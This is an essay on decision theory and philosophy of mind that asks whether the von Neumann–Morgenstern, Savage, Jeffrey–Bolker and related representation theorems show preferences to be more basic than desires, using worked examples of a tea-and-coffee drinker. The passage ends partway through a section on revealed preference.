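# Do representation theorems show that preferences are more basic than desires?

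## Preferences, desires and what the representation theorems prove

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are uncertain what their acts will bring about. Its standard rule is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule requires numerical utilities, but people do not seem to assign numbers to things like a cup of tea or a year of life. A representation theorem proves that numbers of a stated kind can reproduce any preferences that meet certain conditions, called axioms. An agent who meets the axioms ranks her options exactly as someone would who had assigned utilities to the outcomes and was maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known representation theorem in 1944. The statistician Leonard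 Savage followed in 1954, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker in the 1960s.

These results helped to establish a change that had begun in economics, from explaining preferences by utility to explaining utility by preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that economists once largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and that a person prefers X to Y because X yields more utility, by which they meant pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and he advised social scientists to make do with comparisons. When Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, brought numerical utility back, they built it out of preferences. Many decision theorists have since held a preference-first view, on which preference is the most basic conative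 (goal-setting) state of mind, and desire and utility derive from it. On the desire-first view, a preference results from comparing two desires. Whether the theorems favour either view depends first on what "desire", "preference" and "basic" mean, and then on what the theorems prove.

### Desire, preference and the ranking of acts

Philosophers of mind commonly divide mental states into cognitive states, such as belief, which represent how the world is, and conative states, which set an agent's goals. *Conative Phenomenology* traces this division back to the separation of intellect from will in Plato's *Republic* and describes the mainstream position today: belief is the fundamental cognitive state, desire is the fundamental conative one, and philosophers analyse other mental states in terms of the two. For instance, to be disappointed that it is raining is to believe that it is raining and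 to desire that it not be. The preference-first view challenges desire's place as the fundamental conative state.

A desire, in the sense that matters here, is a conative state directed at one thing, and it can be stronger or weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for one if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of it, and find her mind going back to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories hold that desire is essentially a matter of dispositions to feel pleasure, the thing seeming good, the direction of attention, or a form of reward-based learning. All of these theories define what it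 is for an organism to desire p without comparing p to anything else, so Nora's desire for tea doesn't depend on a comparison with another drink.

A preference is a comparative attitude that ranks one thing above another. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences contrasts it with one-place notions such as "is desired". Nora can prefer coffee to tea without wanting either, since she might detest both and detest tea more. If she wants both, we can't tell which she would rather have unless we also know how strongly she wants each. Once we know that, both camps will accept that she wants coffee more than tea, but they disagree about what makes this true. On the desire-first view, it is true because she has two desires of different strengths, while on the preference-first view, it is true because she has a single comparative attitude, and talk of strength is derivative.

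Definitions alone do not settle whether preferences or desires are more basic in the mind, because logicians have defined one-place notions in terms of comparative ones and vice versa. In 1919 Brogan defined the good as whatever is better than its own negation. Similarly, one could say that Nora desires tea if she prefers having tea to not having it. In 1982 van Benthem proposed the reverse, that x is preferable to y when, of the two, x is good and y is not. A parallel definition in terms of badness can give a different result. If x is good and y is middling, only the version with "good" ranks x higher. Hansson and Liu repaired this in 2014 by letting either condition suffice.

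The word "preference" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity matters more to the dispute. Suppose Nora likes fresh coffee better than tea, and tea better than stale coffee, and believes that the coffee at the station café is stale. She ranks ordering tea above ordering coffee. If she learns that the staff brewed a new pot five minutes ago, the ranking flips, although her tastes have not changed. An agent's ranking of the acts open to her is her choiceworthiness ranking, and it reflects both her beliefs and her conative states. Nora's attitude to the outcomes themselves, fresh coffee over tea, does not depend on what she believes about the pot. People call both the ranking and the attitude "preferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) covers both in its working definition, on which an agent who prefers A to B takes A to be "more desirable or choice-worthy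 than" B. But only the attitude to outcomes can rival desire as the most basic conative state. A choiceworthiness ranking depends partly on belief, so it is not a purely conative state, and a desire-first theorist can grant that it exists and guides action.

### Four senses of "basic"

The claim that preferences are more basic than desires may be a claim about constitution, namely that wanting tea consists in having certain preferences, perhaps a preference for tea over going without. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a good argument that numerical utilities must rest on something else in this way. Nobody has the number 5 written in her head next to "tea", so if it is correct to assign tea a utility of 5, some non-numerical fact about the agent must make it correct, just as something other than a numeral makes it correct to call a pencil 19 centimetres long. People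 who think preferences are more basic and people who think desires are can both accept this argument, since it leaves open whether the non-numerical facts are comparisons between pairs of things or desires of different strengths.

A different claim is that preferences are causally more basic than desires. Nora's brain may hold a separate valuation of each drink and produce a comparison only when the menu arrives, or it may hold only comparisons. Everyday explanations mostly sound like the first possibility. In the same textbook, the author says he got out of bed because his sense of duty was stronger than his desire to stay there, which explains the act by the relative strength of two motives. But the way people talk is weak evidence about mechanism, and a preference-first theorist can paraphrase such explanations in terms of preferences.

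One thing can also be prior to another in the sense that an investigator learns about it first. People learned to measure temperature by watching mercury expand in a glass tube, but the heat of a bowl of soup does not consist in the height of any mercury, and the mercury does not make the soup hot. Choices and preferences may be related to utility in the same way, as the accessible evidence from which we infer what we want to know about.

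Finally, one claim may justify another. According to *Savage's Theory* (Joyce 2009), Savage wanted to justify maximising expected utility by deriving it from plausible theses about rational preference. Here statements about preferences come first because they are easier to accept than the rule they support. A desire-first theorist will naturally justify in the opposite direction and say that Nora is right to rank tea above water because of how much she wants each.

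The two views disagree about constitution and causation. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, asks "whether conative states are fundamentally monistic (desire-like) or comparative (preference-like)", which is a question about how minds are built. Priority in measurement or justification can be evidence on this question, but drawing a conclusion about constitution from either requires a further premise. One such premise is that a utility is nothing more than what the measuring procedure delivers. This is a substantial philosophical claim that no theorem in this field contains.

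### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with fixed probabilities. Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may be outcomes or further lotteries, the agent must have attitudes to every such mixture, and she treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same final chances. Write A ≿ B for "the agent finds A at least as good as B", and A ∼ B for indifference. The four axioms are these:

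- *Completeness.* For any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- *Transitivity.* If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- *Continuity.* If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.
- *Independence.* For any C and any p above zero, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.

All four requirements are open to dispute. It is doubtful that a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, as Completeness demands. Many theorists therefore follow Jeffrey and allow an agent's preferences to have gaps, so long as she could fill them without breaking the other requirements. The usual argument for Transitivity is that someone who violates it can be led to lose money for nothing. Suppose a stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She can start with stamp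 A, trade it for C, then B, then A again, and end up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. Continuity rules out any outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say that they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but the encyclopedia's reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

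The best-known counterexample is to Independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais devised it in the early 1950s. In one version, the payoff depends on which of a hundred tickets is drawn. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many of the same people choose $2,500 on 33 tickets over $2,400 on 34, with nothing otherwise. The two problems differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and those 66 pay the same whichever option one takes, $2,400 in the first problem and nothing in the second. By Independence, they should make no difference to the choice. No assignment of utilities can reproduce this pair of choices by expected value, so the theorem does not apply to people who make it and stand by it.

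For agents who do satisfy the axioms, the theorem runs as follows. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) is the sum, over the possible outcomes of L, of each outcome's probability times its u. The function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. If u does the job, so does au + b for any a above zero and any b, and nothing else does.

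Suppose Nora prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Any three descending numbers can represent this ranking, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent between tea for sure and some gamble between coffee and water. Suppose we find, by asking or watching her, that this gamble gives a 70 percent chance of coffee and a 30 percent chance of water. If we set u(coffee) = 1 and u(water) = 0, the utility of tea is fixed, because it must equal the expected utility of that gamble, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

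These three numbers let us predict her attitude to gambles she has never considered. For example, she might be offered a choice between an 80 percent chance of tea and a 50 percent chance of coffee, with water otherwise in both cases. The expected utilities are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she should prefer the gamble on tea. If tea had been worth only a 40 percent chance of coffee to her, the tea gamble would have had an expected utility of 0.32, and she should have preferred the gamble on coffee, though she would still have ranked the drinks coffee, tea, water. The information needed to predict her choice therefore comes from her attitudes to risk, not from her ranking of the drinks.

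The prediction follows directly from the axioms, without assuming what the theorem was to establish, namely that Nora weighs things by expected utility. She is indifferent between tea and the 70 percent gamble, so by Independence we may replace tea with that gamble in the 80 percent chance of tea. An 80 percent chance of a 70 percent chance of coffee is a 56 percent chance of coffee, with water in the other 44 percent. This lottery differs from the even chance only in 6 percentage points, where it gives coffee and the even chance gives water. She prefers coffee to water, so by Independence again she prefers the lottery with more coffee in it. Calculating expected utilities is a shorter way to do this kind of reasoning.

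We can check the uniqueness clause on the same gambles. The table shows Nora's utilities beside two alternatives, 10u + 5 and u².

| | u | 10u + 5 | u squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Tea | 0.7 | 12 | 0.49 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected value, 80% tea, else water | 0.56 | 10.6 | 0.392 |
| Expected value, 50% coffee, else water | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

Stretching and shifting the scale doesn't change the ranking of gambles. Squaring the numbers keeps the drinks in order but changes the ranking of gambles, so the squared numbers do not represent Nora's preferences.

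Measurement theorists call this type of scale an interval scale, and Celsius is a familiar example. We can meaningfully say that one rise in temperature is twice as large as another, but not that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10, because the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Similarly, the step from water to tea is 7/3 the size of the step from tea to coffee on every scale that represents Nora, but the ratio of coffee to tea varies with the scale. The zero is arbitrary too. Water scores 0 only because we chose that value, and the axioms do not distinguish a Nora who loves all three drinks from one who can barely swallow any of them, if both make the same comparisons. The theorem therefore does not supply the zero that ordinary talk of desire seems to have, somewhere between wanting a thing and wanting to avoid it.

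The ranking that goes into the theorem also mixes desire with belief. Nora's attitudes to lotteries already take account of chances, so they belong with her choiceworthiness ranking and not with her attitudes to drinks alone. The procedure works backwards from this mixed ranking to a function that is meant to isolate the conative part. It can do so only because the chances are fixed in advance and she takes them at face value. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explicitly assumes that the agent's credences, her degrees of belief, match the objective probabilities. If Nora suspects that the lottery is rigged, the figure of 70 percent will reflect her suspicions as well as her thirst. Even when the procedure works, the theorem proves only that the numbers exist, not that they describe something in her mind.

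### Dropping the given probabilities

Few real decisions come with known chances. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have good weather records but must still judge how far they apply to that day. The formalism allows for such judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probabilities in an expected utility can be read as objective chances, as von Neumann and Morgenstern read them, or as degrees of belief, as Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey do. It is harder to find a source for the degrees of belief, and Savage derived them from preferences.

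*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) starts from states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, and consequences, which are anything that may happen to her. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and its description includes no probabilities. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first yields a six-egg or five-egg omelet, with a saucer to wash either way.

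For Savage, preference is a ranking of such acts. Loosely speaking, a person prefers f to g if she would decide on f when those were the only two on offer. He thought it very important that decisions settle what a person prefers, at least in principle, and he disliked asking people to introspect. He admitted that this causes trouble, because a person who picks f may be indifferent and have picked at random. One could test for indifference by adding a tiny bonus to g and seeing whether she switches, but, as he also admitted, the tester must already know what counts as a tiny bonus for her.

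His first axiom is an ordering condition that combines Completeness and Transitivity. The next is the sure-thing principle, which plays the role that Independence played for lotteries. It says that if two acts have the same consequence in some state, that consequence should not affect how the acts compare. Suppose Nora is comparing two acts whose consequences depend on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, one act gives her coffee and the other gives her tea. If it lands tails, both give her water. If she prefers the act with the coffee, she must still prefer it when we replace the water with cake in both.

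Credences can be derived from preferences between bets. Suppose Nora can choose which event wins her coffee, with water as the consolation prize. If she would rather win the coffee if the incumbent wins the local election than if a coin lands heads, she thinks the incumbent's victory is more likely than heads. Savage made this the definition of comparative belief, on which F is at least as likely as E for an agent if and only if she finds staking the better prize on F at least as good as staking it on E. Coin tosses can then be used to measure her credence. Suppose she does not care which sequence of tosses of a given length wins her the coffee, so that she considers all such sequences equally likely. If she would rather bet on the incumbent than on at least one head in two tosses, but would rather bet on at least one head in three tosses than on the incumbent, her credence in the victory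 is between 3/4 and 7/8. Using more tosses can narrow this range as far as one likes.

The remaining axioms rule out cases in which this procedure would fail. The prize must be equally good in every state. If coffee tastes better on wet days, so that its utility is state-dependent, an agent may bet on rain because she likes coffee in the rain rather than because she thinks rain is likely. The size of the prize must not affect which event she bets on. She must also care about some prize, because the bets of an agent who is indifferent among all outcomes reveal nothing about her beliefs, even though she may well think some things more likely than others. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek have used this example to argue against the definition. Finally, the states must divide into events of arbitrarily small probability, as the coin tosses do.

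Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that she ranks acts by the sum over states of P(s) × u(f(s)), where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. P is unique, and u is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Savage first derived P from the agent's preferences among bets. Given P, acts can be treated as lotteries over consequences, so he could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive u.

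Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including the constant acts that yield the same consequence whatever happens. A preference between outcomes, such as coffee over water, appears only as a ranking of "coffee, come what may" over "water, come what may". Many of the acts she must rank are impossible. If one of the consequences is drinking lemonade in hot weather, some act has to yield it in a state where the weather is cold. An agent's attitudes to impossible acts are at best extrapolated from her other attitudes, so it is hard to see how those other attitudes could consist in them. The theorem also requires states that do not depend on what the agent does. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot take "I live to eighty" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely, and the sure-thing principle leads to bad advice when acts influence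 states in this way.

Jeffrey's theory avoids both difficulties by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. The agent ranks propositions by how desirable it would be for them to be true, and an act is a proposition that she can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the ways p₁, p₂, … in which it might come true, weighted by how likely each way is given p: Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ | p) + …. If Nora thinks that a hot drink would be coffee with probability 1/3 and tea with probability 2/3, "I get a hot drink" has a desirability of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8. The theory's characteristic axiom, Averaging, requires that "p or q", for incompatible p and q, never rank above both or below both. A further axiom, Impartiality, lets us tell from preferences when two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable. Jeffrey conceded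 that "the axiom is there because we need it". Bolker proved that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking that obeys both axioms, over a stock of propositions in which each can be split into finer ones, can be represented by a desirability function and a probability function. But these functions are much less nearly unique than Savage's. The same ranking can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable, and the desirabilities need not be fixed up to scale and constant either, unless the agent's preferences are unbounded. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to recover all of an agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, James Joyce thinks the result is exactly right, since reasonable conditions on preference should not be enough to settle what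 a person believes. He notes that adding axioms about comparative belief can restore uniqueness, but the theory then assumes facts about belief alongside preference instead of deriving them from it.

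## The case for taking preferences as basic

### From amounts of pleasure to rankings

Preference became basic in economics before anyone had published a representation theorem. Irving Fisher criticised the idea that utility is measurable pleasure in 1892, and Pareto argued for comparisons in 1909. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for excluding amounts of utility from economics, to free the subject from the theory that people act for the sake of pleasure.

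Much of economics can do without measuring amounts of pleasure. If Nora would give up two biscuits for another cup of coffee, but not three, an economist can predict whether she will buy the coffee at a given price without knowing how much pleasure either gives her. Hicks and Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on such rates of exchange, but they still thought of preferences as states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they assumed that people act purposefully and evaluate their options, whereas Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, without referring to the mind.

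But we cannot tell from a ranking of drinks whether Nora will give up a guaranteed cup of tea for a gamble on coffee. Ramsey had worked out in 1926 how to recover the strengths of an agent's desires from her preferences, and *The Logic of Decision*, where Jeffrey presented his own theory, has a chapter on the method. The method starts with a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. Suppose that for Nora, one such proposition is that a certain coin lands heads. We offer her a choice between two bets. The first gives her coffee on heads and water on tails, and the second gives her water on heads and coffee on tails. She prefers coffee to water, so she would take the first bet if she thought heads more likely and the second if she thought tails more likely. If she is indifferent between the bets, her credence in heads is 1/2.

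We can now use the coin to build a utility scale. We set coffee at 1 and water at 0. If Nora finds lemonade exactly as good as an even gamble between them, its utility is 1/2. Anything she finds as good as an even gamble between coffee and lemonade has a utility of 3/4, and we can make the scale as fine as we like by continuing to halve the gaps. We can then use the scale to measure her credences in other propositions. If tea has a utility of 0.7, and she is indifferent between tea for certain and a bet that gives her coffee if a stranger's train is late and water if it is on time, then her credence c that the train is late must satisfy c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = 0.7, so c is 0.7.

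Ramsey derived utilities first and most of the credences afterwards, whereas Savage derived credences first. According to the encyclopedia, the utility of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern was very different from the old measure of pleasure, since "the preference concept was basic" and the theorists built the numbers to fit it. "Basic" here means that preferences came first in the construction. Pareto's complaint was about what economists could measure. Neither point shows that wanting coffee consists in preferring it to other things, so a preference-first theorist needs a further argument for that.

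### An argument from the theorems

The argument that many people have in mind when they appeal to the theorems can be written as follows.

1. Nora's preferences are accessible and well understood. We can find out whether she would rather have tea or water by asking her or offering her both, and she needs no numbers to answer. (Philosophical.)
2. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, one probability function, and one utility function up to scale and constant, reproduce them by expected utility. (Proved.)
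3. Her preferences satisfy the axioms, at least approximately. (Partly empirical, and partly a philosophical claim about what counts as approximate.)
4. Nothing except her preferences gives these numbers a meaning. (Philosophical.)
5. How strongly she wants a thing is a matter of its utility. (Philosophical.)
6. So her utilities, and her graded desires with them, are constructions out of her preferences.

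Savage's theorem doesn't cover all of a person's beliefs and desires. Its probability function assigns credences only to events, which are sets of states of the world. Ordering a drink is an act, so the function includes no credence about which drink Nora will order. The utility function applies to consequences, which must be specific in every respect she cares about. If tea at her desk and tea in a cold station matter to her differently, "tea" is not a consequence and has no utility of its own. Her ordinary desire for tea then gets a number only if somebody adds a way of averaging over the cases. The theorem also doesn't cover the preferences of people who stand by their choices in Allais's problem, because no assignment of utilities yields those preferences when options are ranked by expected utility. A preference-first theorist can assign these people the utilities that fit best, but then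 has to say what makes one imperfect fit better than another.

The claim that preferences are accessible is plausible. If we ask Nora how strongly she wants tea, she may not know what kind of answer we are looking for, whereas she can easily say whether she would rather have tea or water. But the ranking we infer from her choices is a choiceworthiness ranking, which is not purely conative. Ramsey's bets and Savage's acts are both things to choose between, and the strengths of her desires are derived from her ranking of these. Her attitudes to outcomes alone, if they consist only of a ranking, give an order without strengths, as in Hicks and Allen's work. So even if graded desires are constructed from choiceworthiness rankings, it does not follow that preference is the most basic *conative* state. I think the best reply is that the non-conative ingredient is belief. If the construction uses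 only comparisons and beliefs, it uses no separate desire. This assumes that Nora does not rank the bets by consulting desires of different strengths, which is what the desire-first theorist thinks she does.

The case rests mostly on the claim that only preferences give utility numbers meaning. In its favour, economists want to say little about utility beyond what preferences settle. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, observe that most economists would find it meaningless to ask whether an agent's utility in one situation is twice her utility in another. The axioms do not settle such ratios either. If utility measured an independent mental quantity, such as intensity of wanting, we might expect further facts about it, but economists manage without them.

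On the other hand, preferences may only be evidence of utility. Dietrich and List compare economics to archaeology, where the evidence consists of broken pots and pans but the theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still hold that her theory describes the mental states behind them. So even if we can learn about utilities only through preferences, it doesn't follow that claims about utility are just claims about preferences. That further claim needs its own defence, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg have objected that an agent whom we can represent as having certain utilities need not have them.

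One defence is preference functionalism, primarily a view about credence, on which an agent's credences are largely a matter of what she prefers. On a familiar version, to be 70 percent confident of rain is to be willing to bet on rain at certain odds. Ramsey and Savage held views of this type, and so does Patrick Maher, who treats probabilities and utilities as devices for interpreting a person's preferences. We can extend the view to desire in two ways. On the reductive version, Nora's wanting tea to a certain degree just is a pattern in her preferences. On a milder version, it is whatever state typically gives rise to that pattern. Only the reductive version makes preferences more basic in the constitutive sense. On the milder version, a state of desire produces her preferences, as desire-first theorists already believe.

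### Defining desire in Jeffrey's theory

A defender of the reductive version has to explain how a one-place notion such as wanting tea can be derived from a ranking. Jeffrey's theory provides a way to do this, since it ranks propositions of every kind, including "I get tea". In his theory, a proposition is good for an agent if it ranks above the tautology, bad if it ranks below, and indifferent if the two are level. A tautology is a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "either I get tea or I don't". Nora learns nothing from being told it, so its place in her ranking reflects how well she expects things to go as they stand. A good proposition is therefore one that would be welcome news to her.

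Brogan's suggestion that the good is whatever is better than its own negation sounds different. Within Jeffrey's theory, the two definitions agree about every proposition that the agent considers neither certain nor impossible. To see why, write T for the tautology and ¬p for "not p". Since T is equivalent to "p or not p", Jeffrey's averaging formula gives

Des(T) = P(p) × Des(p) + P(¬p) × Des(¬p).

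If we replace P(¬p) by 1 − P(p) and subtract both sides from Des(p), we get

Des(p) − Des(T) = (1 − P(p)) × (Des(p) − Des(¬p)).

When P(p) is strictly between 0 and 1, both p and ¬p have desirabilities to compare. The factor 1 − P(p) is then positive, so the two differences have the same sign, and p ranks above the tautology exactly when it ranks above its negation.

Suppose that "I get tea this morning" has a desirability of 0.7 for Nora and its negation 0.2, and that her credence in getting tea is 0.4. The tautology then has a desirability of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. Getting tea is 0.3 more desirable than the tautology and 0.5 more desirable than going without, so it counts as good by either test.

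We can prove the equivalence without the numbers. In the strict form of Jeffrey's Averaging axiom, if p ranks above q and the two are incompatible, then "p or q" ranks strictly between them. If we substitute ¬p for q, "p or q" becomes the tautology, so the tautology ranks strictly between p and ¬p, whichever is higher. A preference-first theorist can therefore define which things an agent wants using only the agent's ranking.

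The definition also sets a zero point, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem did not. If we give the tautology a desirability of 0, good propositions have positive values and bad ones have negative values. If Nora loves coffee, tea and water, she will normally rank "I get one of these drinks" above the tautology, and if she can barely swallow any of them, she will rank it below, even if she puts the drinks in the same order in both cases.

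Strength of desire is harder to define in this way. If Nora's credence in getting tea rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and nothing else changes, the desirability of the tautology rises to 0.65. Tea is now only 0.05 above it, although having tea is still 0.5 better than going without. The distance from the tautology measures how welcome the news would be, which shrinks as Nora comes to expect it. The distance between getting tea and not getting it is a better candidate for how much she wants tea. But she may still want the tea once she is certain of getting it. At that point, getting tea has the same desirability as the tautology, and the formula leaves the desirability of going without undefined, because its probability is zero.

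Where the zero falls also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Nora has fallen and is sure that her ankle is either sprained or broken. "It is sprained" ranks above its negation, and so above the tautology, which means that a sprain counts as good under the definition. Nora hopes that it is only a sprain, but we would not normally say that she wants to have sprained her ankle. A preference-first theorist could reply that all wanting is relative to the alternatives one takes seriously, much as a person with toothache wants the dentist to pull the tooth. I find this reasonable in many cases, though it revises the ordinary notion of desire. It also leaves the direction of explanation open, because someone who starts with graded desires can use the same formula and say that Nora prefers a sprain to a break because she desires it more.

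### What mentalists claim for preference

Few philosophers who hold that decision theory's preferences are mental states go as far as the preference-first view, though they are often taken to support it. Daniel Hausman argues that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are total because everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and external constraints, does so by influencing preferences. If Jill ranks two jobs only by how much she would enjoy them, that ranking is partial, and it will differ from her preference if she also cares about a promise to her uncle. Jill's preferences are subjective because they concern the alternatives as she understands them, and comparative because, unlike wants, they rank one alternative against another.

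Hausman denies that preferences are psychologically basic. To have a complete and transitive ranking of everything that might matter to her, a person would have to weigh an enormous number of competing considerations, which no human being can do. The rankings people do have emerge from emotions, drives, habits and fears. Economists take these rankings as given because they can often predict behaviour without studying how the rankings formed. On this account, preference is the right starting point for economics, however many desires lie behind it.

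Joyce and the philosopher Richard Bradley describe preferences as all-things-considered judgements about which of two prospects is better. Such a judgement sounds like the result of deliberation rather than something deliberation starts from. Joyce also does not require the preference ranking to yield everything else, since he is willing to assume facts about comparative belief alongside it.

Bradley gives preference a larger role, but mainly in finding out what people believe and want. His doctoral dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), addresses the problem that one ranking can fit several probability functions in Jeffrey's theory. He treats this as a formal version of the familiar problem that a person's behaviour does not settle which beliefs and desires we should attribute to her. He solves it by letting the agent rank conditionals, such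 as "if it rains, I get tea", as well as ordinary propositions. He proves that a rational ranking of these fixes a unique probability function, and a desirability function unique up to the choice of scale. He takes the theorem to show that an agent's choices among conditional options are enough to determine which beliefs and desires we should attribute to her. This conclusion about attribution is compatible with her having had those desires already.

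In a later paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) moves somewhat closer to the preference-first view. He models changes of preference on Jeffrey's account of changes of belief, rather than as mechanical results of intrinsic desires. If this is right, preferences are more than by-products of fixed desires. Showing that desires derive from preferences would still take a further step.

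Dietrich and List aim to establish that decision-theoretic mental states are real. They argue that the best theories of economic decision-making all contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs. Researchers in any normal science, they say, provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories cannot do without, as physicists do with quarks. Since economics is a normal science, economists should do the same. To answer the objection that these functions might correspond to something real but not mental, Dietrich and List appeal to functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays. Beliefs represent the world from the agent's perspective, and preferences motivate her actions. They add that their argument doesn't require full functionalism, since it works even if playing such a role is only a sign that a state is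 mental.

This defence of preferences applies equally well to desires. Dietrich and List explain a trip to Starbucks by saying that Franz had a preference to drink coffee and believed that there was coffee at Starbucks but none in his office. The explanation is just as good if we say that he had a desire for coffee, since the desire plays the same motivating role. Dietrich and List themselves count utility functions, as well as preference orderings, among the things that can play this role. So their argument supports believing in conative states, but it gives no reason to think that comparative ones are more basic.

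The most ambitious of these accounts is Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what he is made of and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. He asks how these facts make it true that Karl believes, desires and means one thing rather than another, not how a real investigator could find this out. His answer is that Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever more or less fits the common-sense principles we use to understand people.

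Two of these principles bear on desire. According to the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, for example, that should be a good thing given those beliefs and desires. In Lewis's decision-theoretic version, Karl's actual behavior should have had the highest expected utility of all the ways he might have behaved. Many strange sets of desires could meet this condition if we paired them with suitably strange beliefs. The Principle of Charity rules most of them out. Under it, we ascribe to Karl the desires that we think he ought to have, or that we would have had in his place, with some allowance for the effects of his upbringing, such as whether it taught him to like raw eel.

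Lewis starts from physical data rather than preferences, and uses them to ascribe to Karl beliefs and desires that come in degrees, "with the zero and unit of desire fixed arbitrarily". Still, some philosophers have read him as relying on a representation theorem. Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson, for instance, take his interpreter to work out Karl's preferences from his behaviour, and then to deduce his degrees of belief and desire from those preferences by Bolker's theorem. There is some excuse for this reading, since Lewis said in a 1993 letter that one of his sources was the project of recovering probabilities and utilities from choices between gambles.

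Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that the reading is nevertheless wrong. On Lewis's view, beliefs, desires, experiences and intentions are identified together, by their places in one causal network that runs from sensory input to behaviour. An interpreter doesn't have to settle Karl's preferences before his desires. The numbers label positions in the network, much as numbers label temperatures. Other things being equal, if one overall state of mind normally leads to more coffee-seeking than another, we label it with a utility function that gives more weight to having coffee.

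If Elliott is right about Lewis, neither preference nor desire has priority in definition. That leaves the causal question of whether Karl's brain holds separate desires or only comparisons. Lewis treated the whole system of beliefs and desires as the unit that has content. He assumed that this system divides into smaller states somehow, but thought that common sense is not a good guide to how.

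## The view that decision-theoretic preferences are not mental states

Lewis regarded decision theory as a systematic statement of what common sense already holds about belief, desire and choice. Many economists instead interpret it behaviourally. For them, to say that Nora prefers coffee to tea is to say only that she does, or would, choose coffee when she can have either, whatever goes on in her mind when she chooses. If these economists are right, the representation theorems cannot show that preference is the most basic conative state, because the preferences in them are not conative states.

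### Preference as consistent choice

In 1938 Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, and he stated a condition that a shopper's choices should meet. If she buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a second, she must not buy the second when she can afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to rule out longer cycles, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A. He showed that shoppers who meet the extended condition have the same patterns of demand as shoppers who maximise a utility function.

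Houthakker's result concerns what a shopper would buy at every possible price, whereas economists usually have only a short list of purchases. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem covers such lists, and *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains it. A shopper reveals a preference for the bundle she buys over any bundle that would have cost no more, and a strict preference over any that would have cost less. Afriat proved that her purchases fit some utility function that rises with every extra unit of every good if and only if her revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

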